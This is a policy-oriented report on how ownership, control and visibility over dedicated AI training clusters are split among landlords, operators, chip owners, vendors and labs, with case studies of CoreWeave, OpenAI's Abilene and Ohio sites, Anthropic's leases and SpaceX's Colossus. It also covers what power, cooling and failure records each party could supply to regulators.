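# Who controls the hardware, firmware, network and software of dedicated AI clusters, and what operators can report

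## Owning, controlling and observing a dedicated AI cluster

A dedicated AI cluster is a large set of linked AI chips that one customer reserves for itself, usually for years. The customer is typically an AI lab such as OpenAI, which uses the chips to train large models or run them for users. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has the computing capacity of about a million NVIDIA H100s, which are GPUs released in 2022. The computing equipment there can draw 824 megawatts, not counting cooling.

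Some AI companies run their own data centers. Others rent because the upfront cost is large and specialists can run data centers more cheaply at scale, as Heim, Fist and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). In the ordinary cloud, customers often share machines. The provider runs software that splits each physical server into several virtual ones, which different customers use at the same time. A lab with a dedicated cluster gets whole servers, and may get them as bare metal, with no operator software between the lab's operating system and the hardware.

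An outsider who knows only that a cluster is bare metal cannot tell whether the provider helps configure or maintain it. The US Commerce Department defined "dedicated" and "managed" products separately in the customer-identification rules it proposed for cloud companies in January 2024. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by the law firm Fenwick, quotes the definitions. A "dedicated" product gives one person all the resources of a physical machine, and the department's example is a bare-metal server. A "managed" product is one where the provider is responsible for some of the configuration or maintenance. A lab's dedicated servers could therefore be managed or unmanaged.

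### From the site up to the training code

The bottom layer of a cluster is its site, power and cooling: land, a building, a grid connection, backup generators, the units that distribute electricity to the racks, and the air or liquid systems that remove heat. Builders divide the floor into data halls. One North Dakota building has six halls, each with 25 megawatts for the tenant's equipment, according to the lease that the site developer filed with the US securities regulator (Applied Digital, *Form 8-K/A*, 2025).

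The halls hold servers, each of which combines several AI chips with ordinary processors, memory, storage and network cards. At this scale some component is nearly always broken, so someone has to be on hand to replace parts.

Firmware is low-level software that is stored in chips, servers, network cards and switches and runs beneath the operating system. It starts the machine and sets many of its limits. Most servers also contain a management processor, a small separate computer that can monitor, restart and update the server even when the operating system is down. Anyone with its passwords can get into the machine without going through the customer's software.

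The fabric is the high-speed network that joins the chips. Training spreads one model over thousands of chips. In each iteration, every chip works on its own part, then the chips exchange results and wait for one another before starting the next iteration, so one slow link can delay the whole job. Network traffic and the cluster's power draw rise and fall with this cycle.

The scheduler, software such as Slurm or Kubernetes that assigns jobs to machines, runs above the operating system. Its records typically include who submitted a job, how many machines the job took, and when it started and ended. The top layer consists of the lab's training code and the data and settings it uses. Information about the model itself (its architecture, the text it learns from, and how far training has progressed) is in this layer, although lower layers hold indirect evidence of some of it.

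All this equipment produces telemetry, which is measurements of its own power, temperature, errors and traffic. In-band telemetry passes through the server's operating system, so whoever administers that system can switch it off or withhold it. Out-of-band telemetry takes a separate route, for instance through the management processor, and continues whatever software the customer installs. A company that controls a lower layer can usually stop everything above it but can rarely read what runs there. Firmware is the exception, since anyone who can rewrite it may also be able to access the software that runs on top.

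### Why one site can have several operators

Five kinds of company are involved in these layers. A site developer secures the land and the grid connection and constructs the building. An operator runs the facility, the hardware or both from day to day. A chip owner holds title to the servers, a chip vendor designs the chips and writes much of their low-level software, and the lab uses the cluster. A company can fill several of these roles or share one with other companies.

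The main source of confusion is the word "operator", which can refer to companies that control different parts of a data center. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets energy-reporting rules for data centers, defines three types of "data centre operator". An enterprise operator manages a whole data center for its own needs. A colocation operator manages and sells space, security, network access, power and cooling to customers who install and manage their own servers. A co-hosting operator also manages the servers, networks, storage and part of the software.

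If a company rents a hall, fills it with its own GPUs and runs them for a lab, most people in the industry would call it the operator of the cluster. Under the Commission's definitions, it is the landlord's "colocation customer", and the landlord has the duty to report. This does little harm when the report covers annual energy figures, but for a report on what the cluster trains, it would put the duty on the company least involved in the training.

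Such chains are common enough to plan for. In the Applied Digital lease, one affiliate owns the land and a second rents it and acts as landlord to CoreWeave, which rents AI computing to its own customers. ServerNews' *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that the cloud company Crusoe will build on Lancium's land at a planned campus in Childress, Texas, and that Lancium will also build the power infrastructure and manage the site. Either firm could be called the operator of that campus.

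Outsiders struggle to determine who owns, operates and uses an AI data center. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings into one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. It warns that the chip owner it lists is "not necessarily" the owner or operator of the facility. It names a chip owner for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for only 71, some of those with low confidence. Epoch AI notes that satellite images are detailed enough to count the fans on a cooling unit but can still leave it unclear who owns the chips and who uses them.

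### Four relations to a layer

Ownership, control, access and visibility are worth considering separately for each company and each layer. A company owns a layer if it holds legal title to it, and controls it if it can change, stop or configure it. It has access if it can physically reach the machine or log in, and visibility if it can observe what the layer is doing, whether or not it can change anything.

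Ownership is easier to establish than control or observation, but it is the least informative. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the computing power that labs use from the computing power they own, because the two figures differ. Owning hardware also doesn't guarantee access to it. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026), a customer who keeps GPUs in someone else's building may have trouble reaching or retrieving them if the host runs into financial distress.

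At a colocation site, one party can have physical access to a server while another decides what happens to it. Under an older agreement of the data-center company Switch, for example, Switch's staff may do light work on a customer's equipment at the customer's request. Switch still controls entry to the site, and may bar the customer's own people after a security violation or in an emergency.

"Can" has two senses here, because a company may be physically able to do something that its contract forbids. A government deciding whom to ask for information needs to know both what a company is able to do and what its contract allows, since a law can override a contract but cannot produce a measurement that nobody took.

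### The landlord and the chip vendor

A colocation landlord runs the electricity supply and can shut down a cluster by cutting it, but its right to do so is limited. Under the terms of 11:11 Systems (2024), a hosting company, a customer who draws too much power first gets a written notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company may limit the power only if the customer fails to act. CoreWeave has stronger protection as a tenant. Its landlord promises to get CoreWeave's consent before doing anything that would reduce the electricity supply, and CoreWeave may take over the contract with the utility if the utility agrees.

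Under the Applied Digital lease, the landlord measures power hall by hall and bills monthly for the electricity that the building consumes. The tenant may use the premises for "general datacenter use", so the landlord has no contractual reason to ask whether the machines are training a model or serving one. In its *Feedback on the draft implementing regulation on Cybersecurity risk management*, the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) told the Commission that colocation operators guarantee never to access their clients' servers and cannot collect data about their clients' processes. EUDCA was arguing for lighter reporting duties, and its statement doesn't clearly separate what operators promise not to do from what they are unable to do. But the Commission's energy rules also suggest that operators may lack data about their customers' computing, because they allow colocation operators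 to gather the required figures from customers, through an anonymous internal reporting mechanism if necessary.

Training produces a rhythm in power use that a meter can record, so "no ability" is probably too strong. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) distinguished training from a declared workload of inference (running finished models). They detected at least 96% of training runs in simulated facility power, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when nobody tried to hide the training and the meter took at least two readings a second. Other heavy computing is harder to rule out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) holds that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from workloads such as climate simulation. Billing also requires only a monthly total, which does not show the rhythm. The landlord of a dedicated cluster therefore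 has a great deal of control over one layer, but the records it needs for its own business give it almost no visibility into the top layers.

In December 2025 the chip vendor NVIDIA announced an optional monitoring service for customers' GPU fleets, and in May 2026 it made the service generally available as Fleet Intelligence. An agent, a small program on each server, streams telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The data cover utilization, power, temperature, memory errors and the links between chips. The service works with any scheduler. On the two newest chip generations it also does attestation, in which the GPU signs a statement of its firmware and configuration, and NVIDIA's servers compare the statement with expected values and return a pass or a fail.

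NVIDIA can therefore host detailed data about a fleet that someone else owns, but it cannot use the agent to direct that fleet, because the agent is read-only. NVIDIA says that the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which would show that a GPU is busy but not which model it is running. NVIDIA does make software for assigning jobs, called Base Command, but TechSpot points out that it works at a different layer. Whoever administers the operating system decides whether to install the agent, which NVIDIA offers to chip owners, operators and cloud tenants. On a bare-metal cluster where the lab runs the operating system, the lab makes that decision, and the company that owns the chips may have less data about them than NVIDIA does.

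### What tenants and providers hide from each other

In ordinary cloud services, too, the provider knows the hardware and the tenant knows the work, and this split disadvantages both. Canini, Benson and colleagues (2025) describe what each side lacks in *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads*. Tenants do not know how the provider has laid out the network, where in it their jobs are running or what capacity is free. Providers often withhold this information for commercial reasons or so that they can change the arrangement later. Providers do not know how the parts of a tenant's job communicate or how its training settings change during the run.

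For example, tenants commonly leave the exchange of results between chips to NCCL, an NVIDIA software library that picks a pattern when the job starts, such as passing data around a ring or up and down a tree. The best pattern depends on the network's layout and traffic, which the tenant cannot see and which may change after the job starts. The provider can see the network but cannot adjust the job. In earlier work that Canini and colleagues cite, communication ran 2.4 times as fast when the provider chose the pattern. Another team lengthened the time between failures about 22-fold by finding defective parts early, a method that needs both the tenant's knowledge of the workload and the provider's measurements.

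Their remedy, HarmonAIze, is a set of interfaces through which tenants and the provider would share a little more information. Tenants would state their requirements, and the provider would make the fast decisions inside each iteration. The provider would announce failures and free capacity, and tenants would make the slower decisions, such as how many machines to use. HarmonAIze has no prototype, and the paper describes the gap without measuring it. But two of its authors work at Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, and a channel for tenants to describe their workloads would have little point if providers could already read them.

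Canini and colleagues concede that tenants with thousands of GPUs may already have something like bare metal, with special interfaces for managing placement, network locality and maintenance. These tenants have closed much of the gap on their own side. The gap on the provider's side remains, and may well be wider in a dedicated cluster, since bare metal takes the provider's software off the server. However, the provider no longer has to work out which customer each job belongs to, because a single customer accounts for all the power and traffic in the cluster. A landlord two contracts away may still not know that customer's name.

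Governments take an interest in these arrangements because oversight of large training runs often relies on what labs report. Heim and colleagues, who propose using compute providers as regulatory intermediaries, warn that labs have growing incentives to obscure the results. An operator's records could give a government a second source to compare with the lab's reports.

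## Operator-managed, lab-managed and mixed arrangements

In an operator-managed arrangement, the operator also runs the scheduler and the monitoring software that the lab's jobs use. In a lab-managed arrangement, the lab runs all the software from the operating system up, regardless of who repairs the machines. In a mixed arrangement, each runs part of the software. For example, the operator might run Kubernetes while the lab installs its own job queue on top.

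Companies usually announce their deals in terms of buildings, chips and gigawatts rather than who manages the cluster, so an outsider usually has to infer the technical arrangement from the commercial one. Five commercial arrangements recur. In a managed cloud, the operator supplies the servers and runs the scheduler. With operator-owned bare metal, the operator supplies and repairs the servers, and the lab brings its own scheduler. In a hosted chip lease, the lab leases the chips itself, and another company (the host) runs the facility that houses them. In a building lease, the lab rents the data center, and the parties have to settle separately who looks after the equipment inside. In the fifth arrangement, one company is both operator and lab, training its own models on a cluster and perhaps renting part of it to a competitor.

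The table lists who runs each layer. A question mark marks an inference, where the companies' public statements leave the matter open.

| Layer | Managed cloud | Operator-owned bare metal | Hosted chip lease | Building lease | Operator and lab at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented case | CoreWeave's managed Slurm | CoreWeave's bare metal; perhaps Abilene | Anthropic Direct | OpenAI in Ohio; Anthropic in Kentucky | SpaceX's Colossus clusters |
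| Site, power and cooling | Operator or its landlord | Operator or its landlord | Developer or host | Landlord | SpaceX |
| Servers and repairs | Operator | Operator | Host? | Lab or its contractor? | SpaceX? |
| Firmware and management processors | Operator | Operator, with some access for very large labs | Host? | Lab or its contractor? | SpaceX? |
| Fabric | Operator | Operator | Host? | Lab or its contractor? | SpaceX? |
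| Operating system | Operator | Lab | Lab? | Lab? | SpaceX for its own work; unknown for Anthropic's |
| Scheduler and job monitoring | Operator | Lab | Lab? | Lab? | SpaceX for its own work; unknown for Anthropic's |
| Training code and data | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Each lab for its own models |

Most of the question marks are on the right. CoreWeave sells standard products and has let outsiders test them, whereas the newer arrangements rest on negotiated contracts that the parties have mostly described only in outline.

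### CoreWeave's three offerings

*CoreWeave*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists CoreWeave's products as managed Slurm on Kubernetes, managed Kubernetes, and bare metal without a managed scheduler. CoreWeave has stopped selling Slurm directly on bare metal, so a new customer who wants CoreWeave to run Slurm gets it on top of Kubernetes. CoreWeave wrote this combination itself and maintains its own version of Slurm. It has also integrated the product with its dashboards, health checks and provisioning software, so a lab that takes the managed scheduler also gets CoreWeave's monitoring.

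The name of the bare-metal product is a little misleading, because CoreWeave's managed products also run on bare metal. Nearly all its customers want whole machines, so it doesn't need to split servers into virtual ones. The bare-metal product differs from the managed ones in that it doesn't include the scheduler.

Much of the physical work is the same whichever product a lab buys. CoreWeave's own employees staff the data centers and repair broken servers. A repaired server waits in a queue until CoreWeave's software adds it to a cluster, and the software restarts it from a clean image before another customer can use it. Who runs the scheduler matters when CoreWeave updates machines that are in use. For managed Slurm, CoreWeave's software checks the scheduler and waits for a machine's jobs to finish. For a bare-metal customer, CoreWeave has no scheduler of its own to check, so the lab presumably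 has to tell CoreWeave when a machine is free. CoreWeave would then know that the server is available, but not what ran on it or for how long.

Even on bare metal, CoreWeave controls one component inside each server. Cloud companies normally separate their customers with the software that creates virtual machines. CoreWeave has no such software, and instead puts an NVIDIA BlueField card in every server. This is a network card with its own processor, known as a DPU, which handles encryption and keeps each customer's traffic apart. Nanos and colleagues write that the "DPU becomes the enforced boundary". CoreWeave's staff program the card. They point out that isolation matters even to a customer who rents an entire data center, since labs also want to keep interns, consultants and partner companies away from some of their work.

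CoreWeave also keeps the management processor largely to itself. It blocks the server's operating system from reaching the processor, because attackers could use that path as a way in. Very large customers can get access by a separate route, which CoreWeave restricts to the machines in their own cluster. CoreWeave has the hardware attest to its firmware before the machine accepts work. A large lab on CoreWeave's bare metal may therefore be able to reach below its own operating system, but on terms that CoreWeave sets and enforces.

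CoreWeave's staff need customer approval for privileged access, so customers have some say over when staff can look inside a running system. CoreWeave also logs what staff do in these sessions, including their keystrokes. But its security rules limit customers too. By default, they cannot use systemd, the standard Linux program for managing background services, or many of the tools that measure how well code uses a chip. Experienced users complained about this to Nanos and colleagues. A lab that wants to tune its training code closely therefore has a practical reason, besides secrecy, to run its own software.

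CoreWeave has licensed its Slurm scheduler to users who run it on clusters not rented from CoreWeave, so the company that makes a scheduler is not always the one that runs it. Most other cloud companies of CoreWeave's type have also added GPUs that belong to someone else, so they operate some GPUs they don't own.

By the time of the review, OpenAI had committed $22.4 billion to CoreWeave, mainly for training, and Meta had committed $14.2 billion. Nanos and colleagues do not report which of the three products either company uses. This would be one of the most useful facts for a government to know about these contracts, because it determines whether CoreWeave holds job records or only hardware records for two of the largest AI developers.

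### Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI at Abilene

OpenAI's Abilene site is harder to place in the table. The cloud company Crusoe started building it with Lancium in 2024. Oracle then leased the site, and it owns the chips that OpenAI uses there. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of capacity, had been "delivered to the customer". Epoch AI estimates that the last two were operational by the start of November.

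Sources disagree about who runs the Abilene site. DCD, a trade publication on data centers, found Oracle recruiting a senior manager of data center operations, three site leads, a physical security manager and at least 35 technicians, and concluded that the site "appears to be run by Oracle". Epoch AI calls Oracle the chip owner "rather than the facility operator". Both could be right if Crusoe runs the power and cooling while Oracle's staff look after the servers. The security manager job suggests that Oracle also controls at least some of the entrances. But DCD relied on job advertisements posted before any of the buildings opened, and Epoch AI makes its remark in passing, to explain how it reads the word "delivered".

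OpenAI could also be called an operator. Abilene belongs to Stargate, a $500 billion data-center venture in which SoftBank is responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, according to DCD, which described the management structure as unclear. The companies involved had already changed once by then. Oracle had first planned to supply the computing power to OpenAI through Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Removing Microsoft required no change to the buildings or the chips.

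Neither source identifies who runs the scheduler. Oracle describes delivering whole buildings, which would fit a managed service as well as it would fit a customer installing its own software on the machines, and OpenAI has the engineers to do that. Oracle is the obvious company to ask about repairs and hardware at Abilene, but whether it could also produce a list of jobs depends on who runs the scheduler, which the companies have not made public.

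### Anthropic Direct and Theseus Infrastructure

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents most of its computing power from cloud companies. Its IPO prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, describes a newer approach called Anthropic Direct. Under this approach, Anthropic leases chips directly and hosts them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate on its behalf, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The first such facility opened in 2026. Anthropic names Fluidstack USA I Inc., part of the AI infrastructure company Fluidstack, as a provider of data center development and operations services.

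Anthropic secures the building first and chooses the chips later. In its amended prospectus, discussed in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company says that it defers its chip commitments "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Its models run on chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, so it can use whichever are available when the building is ready. Anthropic therefore makes a choice that cloud customers mostly leave to the provider, and a landlord may sign a long lease without knowing which hardware will be installed.

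A separate financing company can also own the chips. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The paper does not describe it as having any role in running the machines. A law that required chip owners to report on training would therefore apply to a company that may have a lease and a loan agreement but no operating records.

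Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's hosting partners will secure the land, power and facilities and manage the data centers on an ongoing basis. "Manage" could cover anything from maintaining the chillers to replacing GPUs and configuring network switches. Lockwood divides the work in more detail in online notes on the partnership. In these notes, a developer constructs the building, Fluidstack deploys and operates the chips, networks and storage, and Anthropic runs its workloads on them, though Lockwood put a question mark after Fluidstack's part.

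A project in Louisiana offers some support for this reading. The energy infrastructure company Hut 8 has signed a 15-year lease with Fluidstack for a 245-megawatt data center there that will serve Anthropic, and Google backs the lease payments. ICT Business' *Anthropic Signs New US Data Center Power Deal* describes Fluidstack as managing the clusters as well as the building. If that is accurate, Fluidstack does much of the hardware work that an ordinary cloud company does. Anthropic's workloads would still run under software that Anthropic controls, although none of these accounts identifies who administers the operating system.

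Such projects can involve several companies. The parties to an agreement attached to TeraWulf's *Form 10-K*, for a site in Hale County, Texas, are a landlord called FS AB LLC, a Fluidstack subsidiary and Google. Another company, Aligned, owns property on the land. No AI lab signed the agreement as a tenant. The company that runs a cluster can also gain a share of the building that houses it. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* reports that TeraWulf, a data center developer, is selling its 50.1% of the Texas joint venture to investors led by Fluidstack, its partner in the project.

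In August 2026 Anthropic added another route with Theseus Infrastructure, a company set up to develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Macquarie (2026), the Australian financial group, announced that funds it manages will own Theseus together with GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves. The partners will choose sites together, beginning in the United States. The announcement covers data center infrastructure but doesn't mention chips or servers, so Theseus will probably operate the buildings and leave the computing equipment to others. Macquarie also calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", so there could be other tenants, although each facility is being designed around Anthropic's needs. If a second tenant moved in, a power meter for the whole site would no longer measure one lab's use alone.

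### Building leases in Ohio and Kentucky

OpenAI's largest building lease is for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will "build, own, and operate the data center" under a 20-year lease. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports 17 leases totaling about 8 gigawatts. The first 800 megawatts should become available in 2028.

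OpenAI's announcement did not say who will own the chips, repair the servers or run the fabric. OpenAI expects the site to create 2,500 long-term operating jobs but did not name the employers. SB Energy's history suggests that it will mainly operate the facility rather than the cluster inside it. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) reports that when SB Energy filed to go public, around the start of September, it told investors it had no data center capacity in operation. Until 2025 it mainly developed renewable energy. It has since bought a firm that builds and operates data centers, and it could hire specialists to look after the GPUs, but it seems unlikely to run a lab's scheduler.

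SB Energy won't control the campus's whole power supply either. It told investors that it does not expect to own or operate the gas plants, which a separate SoftBank affiliate is developing. Latitude Media reports that the US government will own the 9.2-gigawatt plant next to the campus. Different companies could therefore hold the records of how much electricity the plant generates and the records of how much each hall consumes.

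NVIDIA has an unusually large role in this project for a chip vendor. The campus will host only NVIDIA hardware, and NVIDIA is working with OpenAI on the campus's design, testing and commissioning. NVIDIA is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts. It reportedly agreed to cover losses of up to $105 billion if OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). OpenAI has not said whether NVIDIA made exclusivity a condition of its support. OpenAI has committed to one chip vendor for a building it has leased for 20 years, while Anthropic can still choose between four kinds of chip when one of its buildings is finished.

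A tenant can also influence a data center's design before it is built. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a 1.2-gigawatt lease with SB Energy (OpenAI 2026). The site is in Milam County, Texas, according to Morrison Foerster, the law firm that advised SoftBank. The firm's *MoFo advises on SB Energy investment* (2026) says the project combines OpenAI's own data center design with SB Energy's construction and energy work. OpenAI would then know in detail how the power and cooling are laid out, even though SB Energy runs them. OpenAI also owns shares in SB Energy, but it expects to hold only a single-digit percentage after the listing, too little to control the company.

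Public documents show the division of work more clearly for a Kentucky site. Anthropic has a 20-year lease on a 401-megawatt data center in Hawesville that TeraWulf is building and expects to own and operate. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, TeraWulf will spend $3.5 billion to $4 billion on the buildings and permanent site infrastructure, and Anthropic will fund the server racks, which will cost about $10 billion. TeraWulf will have about 95 full-time employees there, and Anthropic will also have employees on site.

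Anthropic's presence on the site matters more for control than its payment for the racks, because a lab can pay for hardware that someone else maintains. If Anthropic's staff replace components and administer the servers, TeraWulf's employees will have little reason to touch them. TeraWulf, as landlord, would then hold the power and cooling records, and Anthropic would hold nearly all the others. If Anthropic's staff only oversee a contractor, the contractor will also have hardware records. The passage in the filing doesn't give the number of Anthropic employees or their duties.

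### SpaceX as operator and rival lab

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also develops the Grok models and runs two large clusters called Colossus and Colossus II. In May 2026, it told investors in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II (quoted in Willison, 2026). It also disclosed "Cloud Services Agreements" that give Anthropic access to computing capacity across both clusters. For Grok, SpaceX is both the operator and the lab, so it can observe every layer, from the power supply to the training code, but any report it made as operator would be about its own training.

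Less is public about the rented part. SpaceX owns the GPUs, and the term "cloud services" suggests that it also keeps them running, but Anthropic could be getting a managed scheduler, bare metal or something in between. xAI, SpaceX's AI arm, announced that Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, to improve capacity for paying Claude subscribers. This suggests that the cluster will run finished models, at least at first. But the announcement only describes a plan, and neither company has published a contract clause that would rule out training.

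*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in late May, staff at the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements, which it had kept private, as exhibits to its prospectus. Companies must file an ordinary commercial contract if their business is "substantially dependent" on it. SpaceX replied that its business was not, arguing that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models.

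The customer has since become much more important to SpaceX. A buyer that SpaceX identifies only as "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that this buyer is Anthropic. The contract's clauses on maintenance, access and monitoring remain unpublished.

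Under the terms that SpaceX published in June, either side could give 90 days' notice to end the agreements once the first three months had passed. Anthropic's October prospectus describes amended agreements with longer fixed periods, which prevent either side from giving notice until January 2027 in one case and March 2027 in the other. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the first agreement could end by early April and the second by the end of May.

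The notice clause gives SpaceX power over Anthropic's work, whether or not SpaceX can see any of it. From early 2027, SpaceX can take back the whole cluster with three months' notice and use it to train Grok. CoreWeave's landlord, by contrast, needs CoreWeave's consent to reduce the power supply. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had requested the short term. Losing a third of its revenue would strongly deter SpaceX from taking the cluster back, at least until it found another customer. The clause also means that a government's register of who uses which cluster could be out of date within a few months.

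Colossus II poses a further difficulty because two labs have had access to it at the same time. To report on Anthropic's work there, SpaceX would have to report on a direct competitor, and it would first have to separate Anthropic's share of the power and network traffic from its own. That is simple if each lab has its own halls and harder if they share equipment. SpaceX has not said how it divides the site.

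### Why labs are leasing sites and chips directly

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both signed leases that bypass traditional cloud companies, OpenAI in Texas and Ohio, and Anthropic in Kentucky and through Theseus. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that Anthropic was also discussing a direct lease of up to 1 gigawatt with a developer controlled by the investment firm Apollo. Anthropic told investors that it expects Anthropic Direct to account for a growing share of its computing spending.

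One reason Anthropic gives is scarcity. It says that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its available computing power, and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Leasing buildings early reserves the space and electricity. Another reason is cost. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic used $5 billion of computing power under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those of its multi-year agreements, and wants to replace this with its own capacity. OpenAI cites its long-term training needs and growing demand for its products.

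Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of Anthropic's cloud computing, invest in the company and compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could put their own computing needs first. It also warns that they may "gain insight" into its business and computing requirements, which could help them compete. This second risk depends on what they can observe as operators.

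This statement from Anthropic, which rents from three cloud companies, is some evidence that such companies learn valuable things about the labs they serve. It calls for caution, because companies fill the risk section of a prospectus with anything that might go wrong. A provider can also learn a good deal about a customer's requirements from the customer's orders and forecasts, without measuring anything inside the cluster. Anthropic does not claim that Amazon or Google can tell what a particular job is training. But a lab that worries about what its hosts can learn has a motive to negotiate new contracts that let them see as little as possible.

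Labs that rent from clouds already decide for themselves where their work runs. Anthropic has spent years building what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns work to chips across its providers. Each provider receives only the work Anthropic sends it, so even an operator with complete records of its own cluster could miss how that work fits into the development of a model, which may also have used machines elsewhere.

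The shift will take several years, and parts of it may never happen. Anthropic still relies on the three big cloud companies, and the Ohio campus will have no capacity before 2028. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic puts its total commitments at about $895 billion. Cape Fear Advisors note that almost a quarter of this is in agreements that a party can still terminate or that depend on conditions, such as a partner finding the money or the building. For example, a large part of one agreement with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. It is not yet certain who will operate some of the clusters that Anthropic expects to use later this decade.

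## Power, cooling and hardware repair

The company that runs a facility delivers electricity to the racks and cools them. Who can measure the supply depends first on where it comes from. The Abilene campus draws mainly on the Texas grid, and its gas turbines will eventually serve as backup, according to an Oracle fact sheet (2025). Epoch AI lists two substations there, of 200 megawatts and 1 gigawatt. At a planned Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, on-site gas turbines will supply all the power, independently of the local grid. The local utility would have no record of the campus's consumption, so a government would have to ask whoever runs the turbines.

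Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes in unusual detail how power gets from the substation to the chip at a 150-megawatt site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. The site has five buildings with four data halls each. Each hall has three main switchboards, so one switchboard supplies about 1,400 GPUs on average. Smaller switchboards then feed panels, each of which can supply about four racks of 36 GPUs. A panel reading therefore covers at most about 150 GPUs, while a site reading covers every GPU and the cooling.

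GB200 racks need liquid cooling. Meta's halls have no chilled-water supply, so extra racks beside the GPUs transfer the heat from the liquid to the room's air. Oracle describes closed loops at the Stargate sites, which recirculate the same water. An operator can calculate how much heat such a loop removes from the water's flow and temperature. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so these readings mostly repeat what a power meter records, with a delay while the equipment warms up. The cooling equipment's own power use is a less reliable measure of computing activity because it also depends on the weather. At Meta's site, cooling power rose in summer, sometimes above the planned level.

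Meta polls its critical electrical and mechanical equipment as often as every three seconds. The power supply in each rack measures power draw ten times a second and averages it over one second, and Meta logs that average every few seconds. These readings are too high, so Meta corrects them using the panel sensors, which are more accurate but each cover several racks. The GPUs also report their power draw through the server's software.

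Meta receives all these readings because it owns the building, the servers and the models. In a leased building, the landlord would probably have the readings from the switchboards and panels, the company that runs the servers would have those from the racks, and whoever administers the operating system would have those from the GPUs.

Control over power would split in a similar way. Meta's Dimmer program lowers the power limits of GPUs when the equipment feeding them approaches 97% of its capacity, and it uses the scheduler's data on job sizes to spare the largest training runs. Landlords couldn't run such a program because they have neither the job data nor access to the GPUs' settings.

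### When a server fails

At a large cluster, hardware fails several times a day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, or about nine a day with eight GPUs per server. Hardware caused 78% of them, most often the GPUs' memory. Meta's older Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day. For 100,000 GPUs, Meta reports a failure every 18 minutes. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate, a cluster that size would have a failure about every 50 minutes, so either failures grow faster than the number of machines or Meta counted them differently.

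Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 63 servers with 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, where several companies divide the work. SK Telecom runs the cloud service, the AI developer Upstage trains the model, Lablup supplies the scheduler, and VAST Data supplies the storage. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, or about 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. This count includes machines that only slowed down.

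The table shows how the work in each step is likely divided if the operator owns and repairs the servers. If the lab leases only the building, the lab or its contractor does the physical work.

| Step | Operator-managed | Lab-managed | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Operator; lab for errors in the model | Lab; operator for faults visible from outside the operating system | Machine, time and often a fault code |
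| Stopping or draining the job | Operator's scheduler; lab's code saves progress | Lab | When work stopped and on how many machines |
| Removing the server | Operator | Lab stops using it and reports it | When the server left service |
| Restarting on a spare | Operator assigns the spare; lab's code reloads the model | Lab, if it has a spare | Length of the interruption |
| Repair or replacement | Operator or vendor | Operator or vendor | Faulty part and date of repair |
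| Burn-in and return | Operator | Operator; lab may test again | Test results and date of return |

NVIDIA's driver writes a numbered error code to the operating system's log when it detects a GPU fault. On a lab-managed cluster, the lab reads that log first. In Lablup's data, however, the codes identified the server and time of only 10 of 21 failures. A GPU that slows down may produce no error.

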